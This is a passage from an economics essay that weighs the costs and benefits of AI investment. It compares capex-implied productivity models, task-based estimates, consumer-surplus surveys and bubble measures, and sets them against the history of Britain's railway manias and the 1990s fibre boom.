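The marginal product is the extra output per year from one more dollar of capital. Wachter and Wachter assume that investors require a return of 15% a year after inflation and that capital depreciates by 25% a year, as if equipment lasted about four years. The last dollar of capital therefore has to add 40 cents of output a year, 15 cents to pay investors and 25 cents to replace what has worn out.

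If AI becomes more productive, an extra dollar of capital adds more than 40 cents, so firms build more. Each new data centre adds a little less than the one before, and firms stop building when an extra dollar again adds only 40 cents. In the model, this happens when capital has grown in the same proportion as productivity, so economists can use the amount firms build to infer how much more productive firms think AI has become.

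The five large builders spent $155 billion in 2022. If that was just enough to replace a quarter of their capital, they owned about $620 billion of it. Suppose productivity then rises by a factor m. The firms raise their capital to 620m in the first year and replace a quarter of it in each of the next three, so their total spending in billions is

620 × (0.25 + (m − 1) + 3 × 0.25m) = 620 × (1.75m − 0.75)

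Actual and forecast capex for 2024 to 2027 comes to $2,452 billion, including an estimated $1,090 billion for 2027. Setting the two totals equal gives an m of about 2.7.

AI made up about 3% of the economy before the boom, so a 2.7-fold rise in its productivity adds only about 5 percentage points to GDP by 2030. The paper's much higher figures, up to 58 points, come from assuming a 50% chance of another boom of the same size in each of two years.

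| Further booms | Chance | Extra GDP growth by 2030 | AI's share of output | AI investment per year afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 5 points | 8% | $441 billion |
| One | 50% | 20 points | 19% | $1,186 billion |
| Two | 25% | 58 points | 39% | $3,192 billion |

Only the 5 points come from the spending data. The 50% probability expresses ignorance, since even odds are the most uncertain. In the scenario with no further boom, the money already committed pays off, but AI investment then falls to well under half of its 2027 level.

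The estimate of 2.7 is the same whether investors require a return of 10% or 25%, because the required return cancels out of the calculation as long as it did not change during the boom. If enthusiasm had lowered the required return from 15% to 10%, firms would have built more for that reason alone, and the implied rise in productivity would be 2.2-fold. If the equipment lasts six years instead of four, the estimate is about 2.3. The formula also assumes that all the new building happened in 2024, though most of the spending came later. When Wachter and Wachter move the building to the end of the period, the estimate rises to between 3.4 and 5.0.

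The model assumes an unlimited supply of capital at a fixed return, so it rules out crowding out and holds output outside AI at its pre-boom level. The model's other assumptions allow a rough correction. Wachter and Wachter assume that capital outside AI earns 5% a year and depreciates 7%, so the last dollar of it adds 12 cents a year to output. A 2.7-fold boom raises AI capital by about $1.05 trillion. If all of that came out of other firms' buildings and machines, the rest of the economy would produce about $125 billion a year less, or 0.5% of the model's GDP. The gain would fall from roughly 5.4 points to 4.9. Crowding out therefore makes little difference to the total if the firms are right about AI and the lost investment was worth no more than its owners earned from it.

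Wachter and Wachter accept that their 2.7 figure measures what managers believe. The managers may be caught up in a collective mania, as telecommunications companies were in the late 1990s, or the technology may stop improving. The companies may also be competing for a market that only one of them can win. To check this last possibility, Wachter and Wachter repeated the calculation with each company as the sole survivor. The implied rise in productivity ranged from 2.0-fold for Amazon to 6.1-fold for Oracle, so competition for a single market does not by itself explain the spending. Wachter and Wachter call their estimate an upper bound on the true gain, but note that the gain would be larger if cautious managers had invested too little.

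Even if the managers are right, the result measures only what the firms earn. On a June 2026 call, Jessica Wachter said that the model includes no spillovers and that in it "we all just pay them money" (The Capitol Forum, *Transcript of Conference Call on AI Investment, Productivity Growth, and the Economics*, 2026). She agreed that this makes the GDP figures an underestimate and said that the paper does not answer the social welfare question.

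Martens (2024) used similar reasoning earlier, in *The tension between exploding AI investment costs and slow productivity growth*. Unlike Wachter and Wachter, he did not take firms' high spending as evidence of a large gain. He projected that training a single leading model would cost $60 billion by 2030 if costs kept growing about 2.5-fold a year. He estimated that productivity in advanced economies would have to grow by 3% a year to sustain such costs, and warned that investment might dry up. He also thought hardware spending might pass $1 trillion by the mid-2030s. By Goldman's count, all AI investment, including buildings, reached that level in 2026.

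### Adding up the tasks

A task-based estimate starts from the work that AI can do and ignores the capex. The best known is in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, a 2024 working paper by the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu. It relies on Hulten's theorem, which describes how savings in one part of an economy affect the whole. If a task accounts for 1% of the economy's costs and becomes 10% cheaper, the economy can produce about 0.1% more with the same workers and machines. The gain in total factor productivity (TFP), or output relative to the labour and capital used, is therefore the affected tasks' share of costs multiplied by their average saving.

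MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* reports that about 20% of American job tasks are exposed to AI and that firms could profitably automate about 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. It puts the average saving on labour at 27%. Labour is a little over half of the cost of these tasks, so their total cost falls by about 14%. Multiplying 4.6% by 14% gives about 0.66%.

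The 0.71% figure in Acemoglu's first draft was a total for ten years, or about 0.07% a year, as Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) points out. Acemoglu cut it to less than 0.55% after allowing for tasks that are harder for AI to learn, such as those with no clear measure of success.

A gain of 0.66% in an economy of $31.5 trillion is worth about $208 billion a year. If the gain built up evenly over ten years and then became permanent, it would be worth about $2.2 trillion today at a discount rate of 7%. American AI investment since 2022 totals roughly $1.05 trillion and was growing by $581 billion a year in 2026, so on Acemoglu's estimate about two more years of spending would equal the whole gain. This comparison understates the return on AI investment if the 27% saving already allows for the price of the AI, but it overstates the return by leaving out the cost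 of replacing worn-out servers.

Because the method multiplies its inputs, moderate changes to all of them produce a large change in the result.

| Inputs | Tasks exposed | Profitable within ten years | Saving on labour | TFP gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's | 20% | 23% | 27% | 0.7% |
| All exposed tasks profitable | 20% | 100% | 27% | 2.9% |
| Every input doubled | 40% | 46% | 54% | 5.3% |

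Doubling every input gives about the same gain as Wachter and Wachter infer from the spending, but over ten years instead of seven. According to Martens, Goldman Sachs economists expected a gain of nearly 10%. Martens attributes the difference to Acemoglu's cautious assumptions about how many tasks AI will affect, how much it will save, and how many new tasks it will create.

Some of the inputs are probably out of date. The exposure figure comes from a 2023 study, and the 23% comes from research on computer vision, which may not apply well to language models that write software. AI has improved quickly since then. *Russell's Teapot* (Storm 2026), a Dutch economist's attack on the AI boom, cites the Remote Labor Index, which measures how often AI agents complete real paid freelance projects at least as well as a professional. The best agent had scored 2.5%, but in November 2026 Anthropic reported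 a score of 41.3% for its model Claude Fable 5.2.

Evidence of gains at companies is weaker than those scores would suggest. Storm cites a survey of 6,000 firms in four countries in which about 80% of those using generative AI reported no measurable effect on employment or productivity over three years. The survey is evidence against a boom having already happened, but it can't confirm or refute Acemoglu's estimate, since few managers would notice a gain of 0.07% a year. It also covers a period when most firms were using much weaker tools.

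National statistics offer mixed evidence. The economist Alex Imas, who keeps a running review of the research, first wrote that gains found in individual studies had not reached the aggregate data. By March 2026, Imas wrote in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that a large upward revision showed signs of an AI effect, and that Jason Furman now agreed. The improvement has not continued. In November the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported annual growth in output per hour of 2.1%, at the low end of its range over the previous two years.

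The method also leaves out any benefit that doesn't come from making an existing task cheaper, such as a drug that no chemist would have found without AI. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the paper therefore excludes the most important ways AI could raise productivity, and that faster research alone could double productivity growth. This is a fair objection to calling 0.66% the whole effect of AI, although the doubling is a conjecture. Storm points out that the method also omits the new work AI creates, such as checking its output, repairing brittle code and dealing with security flaws, which he expects to offset much of the saving.

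### Models of full automation

Some economists doubt that today's tasks are a useful guide, because AI might eventually do nearly all of them. *GATE* (2025), by the research group Epoch AI, describes an integrated assessment model of that transition, a type of model that climate economists use to connect physical processes with the economy. One part relates investment in computing power and better algorithms to AI's abilities. Another relates those abilities to the share of work that AI can automate. The third is a growth model, in which automation raises output and some of that output pays for more computing power.

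GATE calculates how much to invest instead of taking the amount as given. It includes adjustment costs, which make rapid expansion more expensive than gradual expansion. Its growth model is semi-endogenous, meaning research produces growth, but new ideas become harder to find, so sustaining growth takes increasing research effort. Users can change the assumptions and see how the results differ.

An example with invented numbers shows why a model of this kind can imply that enormous spending is worthwhile. Suppose full automation would double American output, adding about $30 trillion a year, and that extra investment now would bring it about in 20 years instead of 21. The benefit is one more year of doubled output, and at a discount rate of 5%, that $30 trillion is worth about $11 trillion today. Even with only a 10% chance of success, the investment would be worth about $1.1 trillion, nearly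 twice what the United States spent on AI in 2026.

At the 15% discount rate that Wachter and Wachter think investors require, the same gamble is worth about $180 billion, less than a third of the 2026 spending. The choice of discount rate can change the recommendation more than any fact about AI. The value also depends on whether more computing power would make automation happen sooner, which is hard to test because nobody has automated an economy before. Earlier automation would also leave less time to make it safe, a drawback that belongs in b_A but is left out of models of economic output.

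### What users would want in return

Many people use AI tools for free, so most of what they gain doesn't show up in GDP or company revenue. Consumer surplus is what something is worth to its users minus what they pay for it. *What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026) estimates it by asking American users whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in exchange for a sum of money. Each person saw one of seven amounts between $1 and $500, chosen at random. The share who refused each amount gives a demand curve, and the area under it is the average value per user.

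In March 2026 that average was $124.50 a month. Multiplied by 115 million users and 12 months, it comes to $172 billion a year, up from $116 billion in July 2025. Consumers worldwide paid AI companies only about $14 billion in 2025, so users appear to keep most of the gains. This is consistent with William Nordhaus's finding that innovators capture only a small share of the value of new technology.

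The median user valued the tools at $11.40 a month, far less than the average. Half of users would have given up AI for that much or less. If every user valued the tools at the median, the total would be about $16 billion a year.

Collis showed where the rest comes from in an earlier presentation of survey results. In that survey, 44% of users would have given up AI tools for $1 a month. The share who would have kept them was 42% at $20, 28% at $150 and 12% at $400. Joining these points with straight lines reproduces his average of $98, and about half of that comes from the range between $150 and $400. The total therefore depends mostly on the answers of about a quarter of users.

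These people may rely on AI for their work and mean what they say. But the offers were hypothetical, so refusing one meant giving up no money. If one person in ten would refuse any offer out of suspicion or carelessness, those people alone would add $50 a month to the average, 40% of the total. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge this bias, but argue that it should affect each survey similarly and so distort the estimated growth in value less than its level. They also say the estimate could be too low, because it counts nobody's valuation above $500, although 12% refused that amount, and because giving up AI for a year may be more than 12 times as bad as giving it up for a month.

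Adding this figure to a task-based estimate would count some value twice. Nearly half of the respondents used AI at work, so some of the value they report is the same saving that Acemoglu counts. The survey also leaves out gains to companies and to people who never use a chatbot, along with most harms.

### Estimates of wasted capital

Some critics try to measure the waste directly. In October 2025, analysts at the research firm MacroStrategy Partnership described AI as a bubble 17 times the size of the dot-com bubble and four times the size of the 2008 property bubble. Goldstein's *The AI bubble is 17 times the size of the dot-com frenzy* explains the method of Julien Garran, one of the analysts, which uses a rule from the Swedish economist Knut Wicksell. By this rule, an economy allocates capital efficiently when the average company borrows at two percentage points above the growth rate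 of nominal GDP (GDP before adjusting for inflation). If companies borrow more cheaply, they invest in things that are not worth the cost. Garran adds up how far borrowing rates fall below that level over time and treats the total as misallocated capital.

The calculation uses no information about AI. Its total includes housing, offices, venture capital and NFTs (digital collectibles). If companies had built hospitals instead of data centres at the same interest rates, Garran would have found the same amount of waste. Most of the shortfall also seems to predate the boom, since Goldstein attributes it to a decade when the Fed's bond-buying held down borrowing costs.

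Wicksell's rule works badly when prices or output rise suddenly. American nominal GDP grew by more than 10% in 2021 as the economy reopened, while companies could borrow at around 3%. Under the rule they should have paid over 12%, so 2021 counts as a year of extreme misallocation regardless of what companies spent the money on. Cheap credit may well encourage bad investments, but the gap between an interest rate and GDP growth does not measure how much money was lost.

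Garran also argued that language models had reached the limits of scaling, the practice of improving them with more computing power. He pointed out that GPT-5 had cost far more than GPT-4 without being noticeably better. The jump on the Remote Labor Index since then has made that argument outdated. His claim that AI companies have little power to set prices, because competitors catch up easily, has held up better.

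The break-even condition gives a sounder way to estimate waste. If a dollar invested in data centres brings in 30 cents a year but needs to bring in 40 to break even, the investment is worth 75 cents and its owners have lost 25. A shortfall of that size on the $2,452 billion in Wachter and Wachter's calculation would cost investors about $613 billion. Storm argued in an earlier paper that $5 trillion of data-centre investment planned for 2026 to 2030 would not pay off, because revenue would grow too slowly and the cost of running models would keep rising. The same shortfall on that investment would cost $1.25 trillion.

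These would be losses to investors, and society's loss could be smaller. If data centres earn too little because rival companies cut their prices, as both Garran and Storm expect, much of what investors lose goes to customers as cheaper services. But if nobody wants the computing power, the steel, chips and labour have been wasted. Garran's method cannot separate these two cases, which an estimate of misallocation has to do.

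### The value of the last dollar

Most of these methods estimate the total value of AI, but a claim about opportunity cost concerns the value of additional investment. Someone who thinks the next $100 billion should go to power lines instead of data centres can accept that AI is useful and need only show that those data centres would add less value than the power lines.

In Wachter and Wachter's model, a dollar of AI capital produces $1.20 a year on average, but the last dollar adds 40 cents. Dividing AI's total output by the money invested therefore overstates the value of the last dollar threefold.

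Their model can also show what happens if the companies build for a 2.7-fold rise in productivity and get a smaller one. The table gives the yearly return on all the capital added during the boom, then on the last dollar of it. Both returns are net of the cost of replacing worn-out equipment. The final column gives what that last dollar is worth to investors at a 15% discount rate.

| Actual rise in AI productivity | Average return on the added capital | Return on the last dollar | Value of the last dollar |
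|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7-fold | 29% | 15% | $1.00 |
| 2-fold | 19% | 8% | $0.82 |
| 1.5-fold | 11% | 2% | $0.68 |
| None | 3% | −4% | $0.52 |

Wachter and Wachter assume that other capital earns 5%. If productivity rises 1.5-fold, AI investment as a whole earns well over 5%, but the last dollar invested earns well under 5%. A proponent who says that AI investment has been worthwhile and a critic who says that there is too much of it would then both be right. By the same formula, this is true for any productivity rise between about 1.1-fold and 1.75-fold. Above that range, even the last dollar earns more than 5%.

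The value in the top row is exactly $1.00 because Wachter and Wachter assumed that the last data centre breaks even, so it is not evidence that the last dollar is worth its cost.

The same problem is worse for consumer surplus. The survey asks how much money people would want in exchange for losing every AI tool at once, but no single data centre determines whether people have AI at all. If companies had built a tenth less in 2026, users might have had slower replies or a slightly weaker model, but they would have kept most of the surplus.

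Changes in the surplus come closer to the value of extra spending. Nguyen's *What is generative AI worth?*, a page that tracks the surveys, puts the total at $183 billion in July 2026, $67 billion more than a year earlier. American AI investment is $581 billion a year, so the increase is about 12 cents of extra surplus a year for each dollar invested. Existing tools would have attracted some of the new users without the extra investment. From March to July, the average value per user fell slightly, and all the growth came from new users, who may value the tools less than early users did.

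If those 12 cents faded at the same rate as the equipment wears out, they would be worth about 30 cents today at the 15% rate. Adding that 30 cents to the private value of the last dollar gives about $1.30 if the firms are right about productivity and just under $1.00 if the true rise is 1.5-fold. In the invented example at the start, a dollar of AI investment cost society between $1.08 and $1.23, so only the higher figure would justify the spending, and it would do so under either set of displacement shares. Gains to business customers would raise both figures and harms would lower them, but the result would still depend heavily on whether the firms have forecast their own productivity correctly.

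## Can a boom that ruins investors still benefit society? The case of the railways

People who expect customers to gain much of what AI investors lose often compare AI with Britain's railways, which cost many Victorian investors their savings but left the country with a national network. Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, thinks financial bubbles are bad but industrial ones may do some good. In *Are bubbles good, actually?*, Harford (2025) explains the reasoning behind this view and asks historians whether the railways support it.

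### Why a mania might help

When an entrepreneur shows that an idea works, competitors copy it and push down the price, so customers receive most of the benefit. Careful investors foresee this and don't invest. In a mania, investors overestimate what they will earn, so they fund things that are worth having but would not otherwise have been built.

Suppose a railway would cost £1 million and bring benefits worth £3 million, of which its owners could collect £800,000. A careful investor refuses to build it, and society misses a net gain of £2 million. Someone who overestimates the income by 50% expects £1.2 million and builds the line. She loses £200,000, but society as a whole is £2 million better off.

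Equally optimistic investors would also fund a second line beside the first. If that line also cost £1 million, collected £700,000 mostly by taking the first line's passengers, and added only £200,000 of new benefits, society would lose £800,000. The losses from three such duplicates would exceed the gain from the useful line. A mania therefore benefits society only if it funds enough useful projects to outweigh the wasteful ones.

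The usual evidence that investors fund too little innovation is that innovators keep only a small share of the value they create. *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (Nordhaus, 2005) estimated this share for American businesses between 1948 and 2001. Many writers quote 2.2%, which comes from Nordhaus's 2004 working paper, while Harford gives 3.7%. Everyone else gained about 44 times as much as the innovators by the first figure and 26 times as much by the second, so either figure supports the argument.

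The "alchemist fallacy" is the mistake of learning to turn lead into gold and forgetting that gold will become cheap once everyone can do it. Nordhaus blamed it for the bubble in technology shares in the 1990s. His estimate can therefore explain both why a mania might be useful and why its investors lose money. But it is an average over all technological progress in American business, and the extra projects that people fund only in a mania may be worth much less.

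Economist Carlota Perez offered a historical version of the theory in *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002). As Stratechery's *The Benefits of Bubbles* summarises it, speculators first pay for more infrastructure than anyone can use profitably, in what she calls the installation phase. After a crash ruins them, other businesses use that infrastructure in the deployment phase. Perez found such crashes in the Industrial Revolution and in the histories of railways, electricity and cars, and considered the bubbles necessary.

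*Boom* (2024), by Byrne Hobart and Tobias Huber, adds that investors can lower one another's risk by investing at the same time. Online shops made more sense once internet providers and search engines existed, and the shops paid for advertising that funded free websites, which gave people a reason to go online. Hobart and Huber call this kind of boom an inflection bubble, in which investors bet that the future will be very different from the past. They consider it much less harmful than the kind that produced the 2008 housing crash.

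Bubbles are easier to sort into these two types after they have burst. Anyone who studies only the manias that left a useful technology behind will overestimate how often that happens. Reuters' *There's no such thing as a 'good' bubble* also objects that Hobart and Huber ignore how severe the busts were. Hobart told Stratechery that their book was meant to persuade readers to quit their jobs and start something ambitious.

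### Bubbles chosen without hindsight

Haddad, Ho and Loualiche (2022), in *Bubbles and the Value of Innovation*, avoided this problem by identifying bubbles with a rule based on share prices. An industry counted as in a bubble if its shares had at least doubled in two years, beaten the market by at least 100 percentage points over that time, and risen by more than half over five years. The rule picked out 74 cases between 1962 and 2017, counting each industry once for each year it qualified. They accept that some of these were probably real booms.

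American inventors received about 15% more patents in a given field of technology during a bubble. Investors also overpaid for them. When a company was granted a patent, its share price rose about 30% more than it would have for a similar patent in normal times. Over the next five years the company's profits, sales and productivity were about the same as usual, which suggests that the extra patents were about as useful to their owners as ordinary ones. This part of the evidence favours the productive-bubble theory, since the bubbles brought more innovation at the investors' expense.

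The effect on competitors is less encouraging. When its rivals innovate, a company normally loses sales and its share price falls. In a bubble it loses just as many sales, but its share price barely moves. Haddad and colleagues explain this by assuming that investors disagree about which company will win. The people most optimistic about a company own its shares, and they do not see its rivals as a threat.

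They conclude that a government should tax the creation of new firms during a bubble, and derive the best rate:

tax = 1 − (1 − share of profits taken from rivals) × (true value ÷ market value)

Suppose that a new firm takes 30% of its profits from existing firms. The formula gives a tax of 30% if share prices are accurate, and 50% if a bubble raises the firm's market value to 1.4 times its true value.

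The formula counts firms' profits but leaves out the spillovers that the productive-bubble theory depends on, which are gains to customers and the ideas that firms learn from each other. The paper's estimates suggest that leaving out this learning is a large omission. A company's sales are about 1.7% higher when firms working on related technologies innovate 10% more, but only 0.2% lower when direct competitors do. These figures average over all years, and companies may learn less from each other during bubbles, but the estimates still make it hard to justify a tax based on competitors' losses alone.

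*Investment cycles and startup innovation* (Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2013) followed 12,285 American start-ups that received their first venture capital between 1985 and 2004. Those funded in a busy quarter had a 35% chance of going bankrupt, compared with 20% for those funded in a quiet quarter. But among the start-ups that went public, those funded in a busy quarter were worth $54 million more and had more patents, which other inventors cited more often.

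New technologies could explain this pattern if they both attract money and are risky. To separate the effect of the money, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf looked at how much buyout funds had raised five to eight quarters earlier. Buyout funds invest in established companies, but pension funds and endowments tend to give money to buyout and venture funds at the same time, so start-ups can receive more money for reasons unrelated to their ideas. This extra money also went to riskier companies.

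Fewer of the start-ups funded in busy quarters went public, so the paper does not show that they were worth more on average. Only experienced investors achieved the larger successes, while the others just funded more failures. *Venture Capital Booms and Startup Financing*, a later review by Janeway, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, emphasises that booms and busts can change which firms receive money, and so the direction of innovation, regardless of the opportunities available. The finding fits AI start-ups better than data centres, because several hyperscalers installing similar chips are not testing many different ideas.

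### Britain's railway manias

The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko has studied Britain's three railway manias, of the 1830s, 1840s and 1860s. In *This time is different*, Odlyzko (2010) argues that the first was wildly speculative but still made money for its investors. He compares its spending, relative to the size of the economy, to about $2 trillion in the United States of 2010. He told Harford it was a success "for those investors who persevered".

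The British railway mania of the 1840s was larger, relative to the economy, than the AI boom. Odlyzko puts its total cost at the equivalent of $4 trillion to $5 trillion in the modern United States, about four times what Americans invested in AI between 2022 and the end of 2026. By the usual estimates, railway spending peaked at around 7% of British GDP in 1847, while American AI investment was a little under 2% of GDP in 2026. In 1847 the railways employed about twice as many labourers as the British Army had soldiers.

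Odlyzko (2016), in *The Early British Railway System, the Casson Counterfactual*, compares the network with what investors expected around 1845. The expected figures are approximate because he assembled them from business plans, parliamentary records and the profits investors hoped for.

| British railways | 1844 | 1853, as investors expected | 1853, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miles | 2,148 | 11,500 | 6,805 |
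| Capital cost per mile | £34,000 | £23,000 | £38,900 |
| Annual revenue per mile | £2,330 | £3,000 | £2,530 |
| Share of revenue from passengers | 68% | 64% | 47% |

By 1853 investors had put £265 million into the railways, enough to build 11,500 miles at the cost they had expected. They got 59% of that distance. Revenue per mile was also lower than they had hoped, but by a much smaller margin than the overrun in costs. Of the total, £192 million had come since 1844, and annual revenue had grown by £12.2 million in that time. If running costs took a third of the added revenue, as the planners assumed, the new money was earning about 4% a year, compared with the 10% investors had hoped for.

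The best-known index of railway shares fell by 64% between the summer of 1845 and the end of 1849, while Reuters puts the average fall from the peak at 85%. Charles Darwin, John Stuart Mill and the Brontë sisters were among the shareholders. Society lost the resources that went into badly planned lines, but some of the shareholders' losses were transfers to other people. George Hudson, who controlled four of Britain's largest railway companies, gained at other shareholders' expense by having his companies buy shares from him at more than the market price. He also paid dividends out of newly raised capital.

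Odlyzko (2010), in *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets*, argues that investors had trustworthy figures showing that demand would be too low. Other economic historians think dividends, growth and risk can explain railway share prices throughout the period, without any collective delusion. If they are right, the investors made a reasonable bet that failed. That would weaken the theory that Britain needed a mania to get its railways, because investors would have paid for them without one.

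Shareholders usually paid for their shares in instalments, and railway companies demanded many of these in 1846 and 1847. Britain was also sending gold abroad to pay for grain after poor harvests. Credit ran short, and merchants and several banks failed. In October 1847 the government let the Bank of England exceed the legal limit on its banknotes, provided it charged at least 8% interest on its loans.

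James Wilson, the founder of *The Economist*, argued at the time that the railways were absorbing the working capital of trade. Merchants and manufacturers who relied on short-term credit to buy inventory were the most exposed. The damage done by the railways is hard to separate from that done by the poor harvests, which would have drained gold from the Bank of England even without the railways.

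Reuters partly blames the mania for the banking crisis. William Quinn, co-author with John Turner of *Boom and Bust*, a history of financial bubbles, finds the 1840s somewhat reassuring because he thinks a bubble does limited damage when banks stay out of it. The two views are compatible because individual savers paid for almost all the railways. The mania could therefore take money away from banks and merchants without leaving the banks with much bad railway debt. Quinn told Harford in late 2025 that the same might be true of AI, but the hyperscalers have borrowed far more since then.

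The mania of the 1860s involved more borrowing and financial engineering, and ended when Overend, Gurney, a large London finance house, collapsed in 1866. *The Railway Mania of the 1860s* reports that the network grew from 10,433 miles in 1860 to 15,537 in 1870, at a cost of £175 million. Odlyzko called this mania a disaster for investors and told Harford that it is debatable whether the social gains exceeded their losses.

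### How much of the network was waste?

In *The World's First Railway System* (2009), economist Mark Casson designed an alternative to Britain's 1914 network. He replaced about 20,000 miles of line with 13,000 that he argued would have served the country equally well. He estimated that this would have cut construction costs by about 25%, less than the cut in mileage, because his version needed better facilities in some places. Odlyzko calculates that the saving was worth around 15% of a year's GDP, since Britain had spent about 60% of a year's GDP on railways by 1913. A shorter network would also have cost less to run.

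Railway experts of the 1850s made similar estimates. Samuel Laing, a railway chairman, told a parliamentary committee in 1853 that about a quarter of the money had been wasted. Robert Stephenson, the leading engineer of the period, first guessed 14% to 18%, then raised his figure to about 25% over the next few years.

Quinn says this inefficiency still causes problems and blames it on funding the railways through a bubble instead of central planning, which was common in Europe. In 1844 and 1845, a department of the Board of Trade, a government ministry, reviewed proposed lines for Parliament. Casson argued that most of the waste could have been avoided if the department had kept and expanded this role. According to Railway Gazette's *Book review*, his hypothetical network was meant to be the best that anyone could have built with the knowledge of the time.

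Odlyzko accepts Casson's network but disputes that claim. Casson designed it for the traffic of 1914 using a gravity model, in which traffic between two towns rises with their populations and falls with the distance between them. British planners in 1845 had no such model. They also expected each line's traffic to settle at a constant level within a year or two. Odlyzko found no pre-1850 prospectus that projected continued growth.

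Most people in the 1840s also believed that railways would mainly carry passengers between large cities, so they wanted lines as straight as possible, even if these bypassed the towns in between. The Manchester and Leeds Railway expected its average passenger to travel 31 miles, but the actual average in early 1843 was about 14. Sir Robert Peel, the prime minister, was enthusiastic about direct lines, and the Board of Trade's department backed one that bypassed Birmingham. Even Stephenson, who later condemned direct lines, was an engineer for one of the most prominent.

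Odlyzko concludes that a stronger planning department would probably have built more lines. The engineer John Hawkshaw said much the same at a meeting in 1852, and none of the leading engineers there is on record as disagreeing. The actual department seems to have made little difference to Parliament, which passed 49% of the railway bills it considered in 1845, with the department's advice, and 49% in 1846, without it.

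His argument about planning in 1845 is convincing, but it does not cover every alternative. He thinks Parliament could have avoided some of the waste by intervening more in the second half of the century. Investors who knew how railways were really used would also have been less keen to buy shares, which would have prevented both the mania and many of the direct lines.

### Railways compared with what?

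Economists have mostly measured the value of railways by imagining an economy without them. The standard measure is the social saving, or how much more it would have cost to move the same goods by the next best means:

social saving = (cost per ton-mile without railways − cost per ton-mile by rail) × ton-miles carried by rail

If railways carried 10 billion ton-miles a year at 1 cent each, and canals and wagons would have charged 3 cents, the social saving would be $200 million a year. This overstates the loss society would suffer without railways, because people would ship less at three times the price. It also leaves out industries that could not have existed without cheap transport, which understates the loss.

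Robert Fogel used the method in *Railroads and American Economic Growth* (1964). He estimated that carrying farm products without railways in 1890 would have cost the United States about 2.7% of its national product, far less than most historians had assumed. In a 2016 paper, Dave Donaldson and Richard Hornbeck used land prices instead. They measured how cheaply each county could trade with every other and found that farmland gained value as this access improved. They estimated that removing all railways in 1890 would have cut the value of farmland by about 60%, equivalent to losing about 3.2% of national product a year.

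Hornbeck and Martin Rotemberg later included manufacturing and found a much larger effect. They estimated that American productivity would have been about a quarter lower without railways. They found that many factories were too small, so that an extra dollar of inputs produced well over a dollar of output, whereas Fogel's method assumes that labour and materials were already equally valuable everywhere. Railways brought customers to these factories and helped them grow. The same reasoning implies that crowding out does more harm, because a factory that loses its credit may have been worth much more to society than to its owner.

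The economist Gary Hawke estimated that railways saved England and Wales the equivalent of about 6% to 11% of national income in 1865. The network had cost roughly half a year's national income by then, so each £100 invested was saving society well over £10 a year on average.

These estimates all compare railways with no railways. But Britain already had about 2,200 miles of line in 1844, and the profits from the 1830s would have attracted more money even without a mania. The remark that investors lost their shirts but "we got railways" credits the mania with the whole network, when it should be credited only with giving people lines earlier than they would otherwise have had them.

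The 1850s, between the second and third manias, give a rough idea of how fast Britain would have built railways without the mania of the 1840s. The network grew by about 380 miles a year in the 1850s, compared with more than 700 a year from 1844 to 1850. If Britain had built at the slower pace from 1844, it would have reached its 1850 mileage around the end of 1855, and the average line would have opened about three years later than it did. The delay might have been longer, since some of the demand in the 1850s came from businesses that had grown up around lines built during the mania. It might have been shorter if investors who lost money in the 1840s were unusually cautious afterwards.

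Suppose investors in the mania spent £100 on lines that brought £7 or £10 a year in social benefits, more than the £4 their owners earned but no more than Hawke's average for the whole network. Building later would have lost the first years of those benefits but saved interest on the spending, at about the 3% the British government paid at the time. If slower building had avoided all of the waste, the same service would have cost £75.

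| Yearly social benefit per £100 spent | Average delay without the mania | Net gain from the mania if slower building would have cost £75 | Net gain if it would have cost £100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| £7 | 3 years | −£12 | +£11 |
| £10 | 3 years | −£3 | +£20 |
| £7 | 6 years | +£1 | +£22 |
| £10 | 6 years | +£17 | +£38 |

With a delay of three years, the result depends on whether slower building would have avoided the waste. Odlyzko's evidence suggests that it would have avoided some, even without a planner. News of the gravity model had reached Britain from Belgium by mid-1846, and experts widely regarded direct lines as costly mistakes by the early 1850s. A company choosing its route in 1853 was therefore less likely to build a direct line than one choosing in 1845. The true result for the 1840s is probably between the last two columns, so the mania may have brought a modest gain or a modest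 loss.

Higher interest rates weaken the case for the mania. At the 8% that the Bank of England charged in October 1847, for every £100 invested, lines worth £7 a year would lose £3 even if slower building had wasted just as much money, and lines worth £10 a year would gain only £5. If the mania cost about a quarter of a year's national income, every 1% of annual income lost in the slump caused by the crash would add £4 to the cost of each £100 invested.

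Reuters' list of busts suggests that this last cost can be large. Britain's canal mania led to a commercial crisis in 1793, and 25 years after the mania one canal in five still paid no dividend, though canals made coal cheaper to move. American companies laid about 30,000 miles of track between 1865 and 1873. The failure of Jay Cooke & Company, a bank heavily involved in railway finance, then set off a panic and a depression that lasted for the rest of the decade. Other forces, including tight money after the Civil War, also prolonged that slump. Even so, a boom that brings a benefit forward by three years but contributes to six years of high unemployment could easily do more harm than good.

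Odlyzko does not think railways are a good model for AI. He told Harford that people at least understood how railways worked and what they were supposed to do. Reuters similarly argued in 2025 that railways, cars and the internet were proven technologies during their bubbles, while AI was not. AI's mathematical results in 2026 have weakened the claim that it might not work, but they provide little evidence about whether customers will pay enough to cover its cost.

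Applying the railway calculation to AI would require estimating how much later AI would have gained the same abilities with less spending. The calculation would also have to allow for depreciation, because many of the servers installed in 2026 will have worn out by 2032. A railway built too early could still carry passengers when demand grew, and British railway revenue doubled between 1849 and 1857, after investors had given up hope.

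## What did the fibre boom leave behind, and would data centres leave as much?

American telecommunications companies laid tens of millions of miles of optical fibre in the late 1990s, most of it for internet traffic that did not yet exist. Investors lost heavily, but other businesses later used the cable to carry online shopping, cloud computing and video. People who expect an AI bust to leave something useful behind often cite this episode. However, most of the money spent on data centres goes on chips, which do not last for decades as glass fibre does.

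### The telecoms boom

*Big tech spending on AI data centers and infrastructure*, a blog post from the engineering society IEEE ComSoc, puts fibre spending between 1998 and 2000 at over $100 billion, or roughly 1% of one year's American GDP. Total telecommunications investment, including fibre, peaked at 1.5% of GDP in a single year. Level 3, one of the new fibre companies, was spending about $110 million a week.

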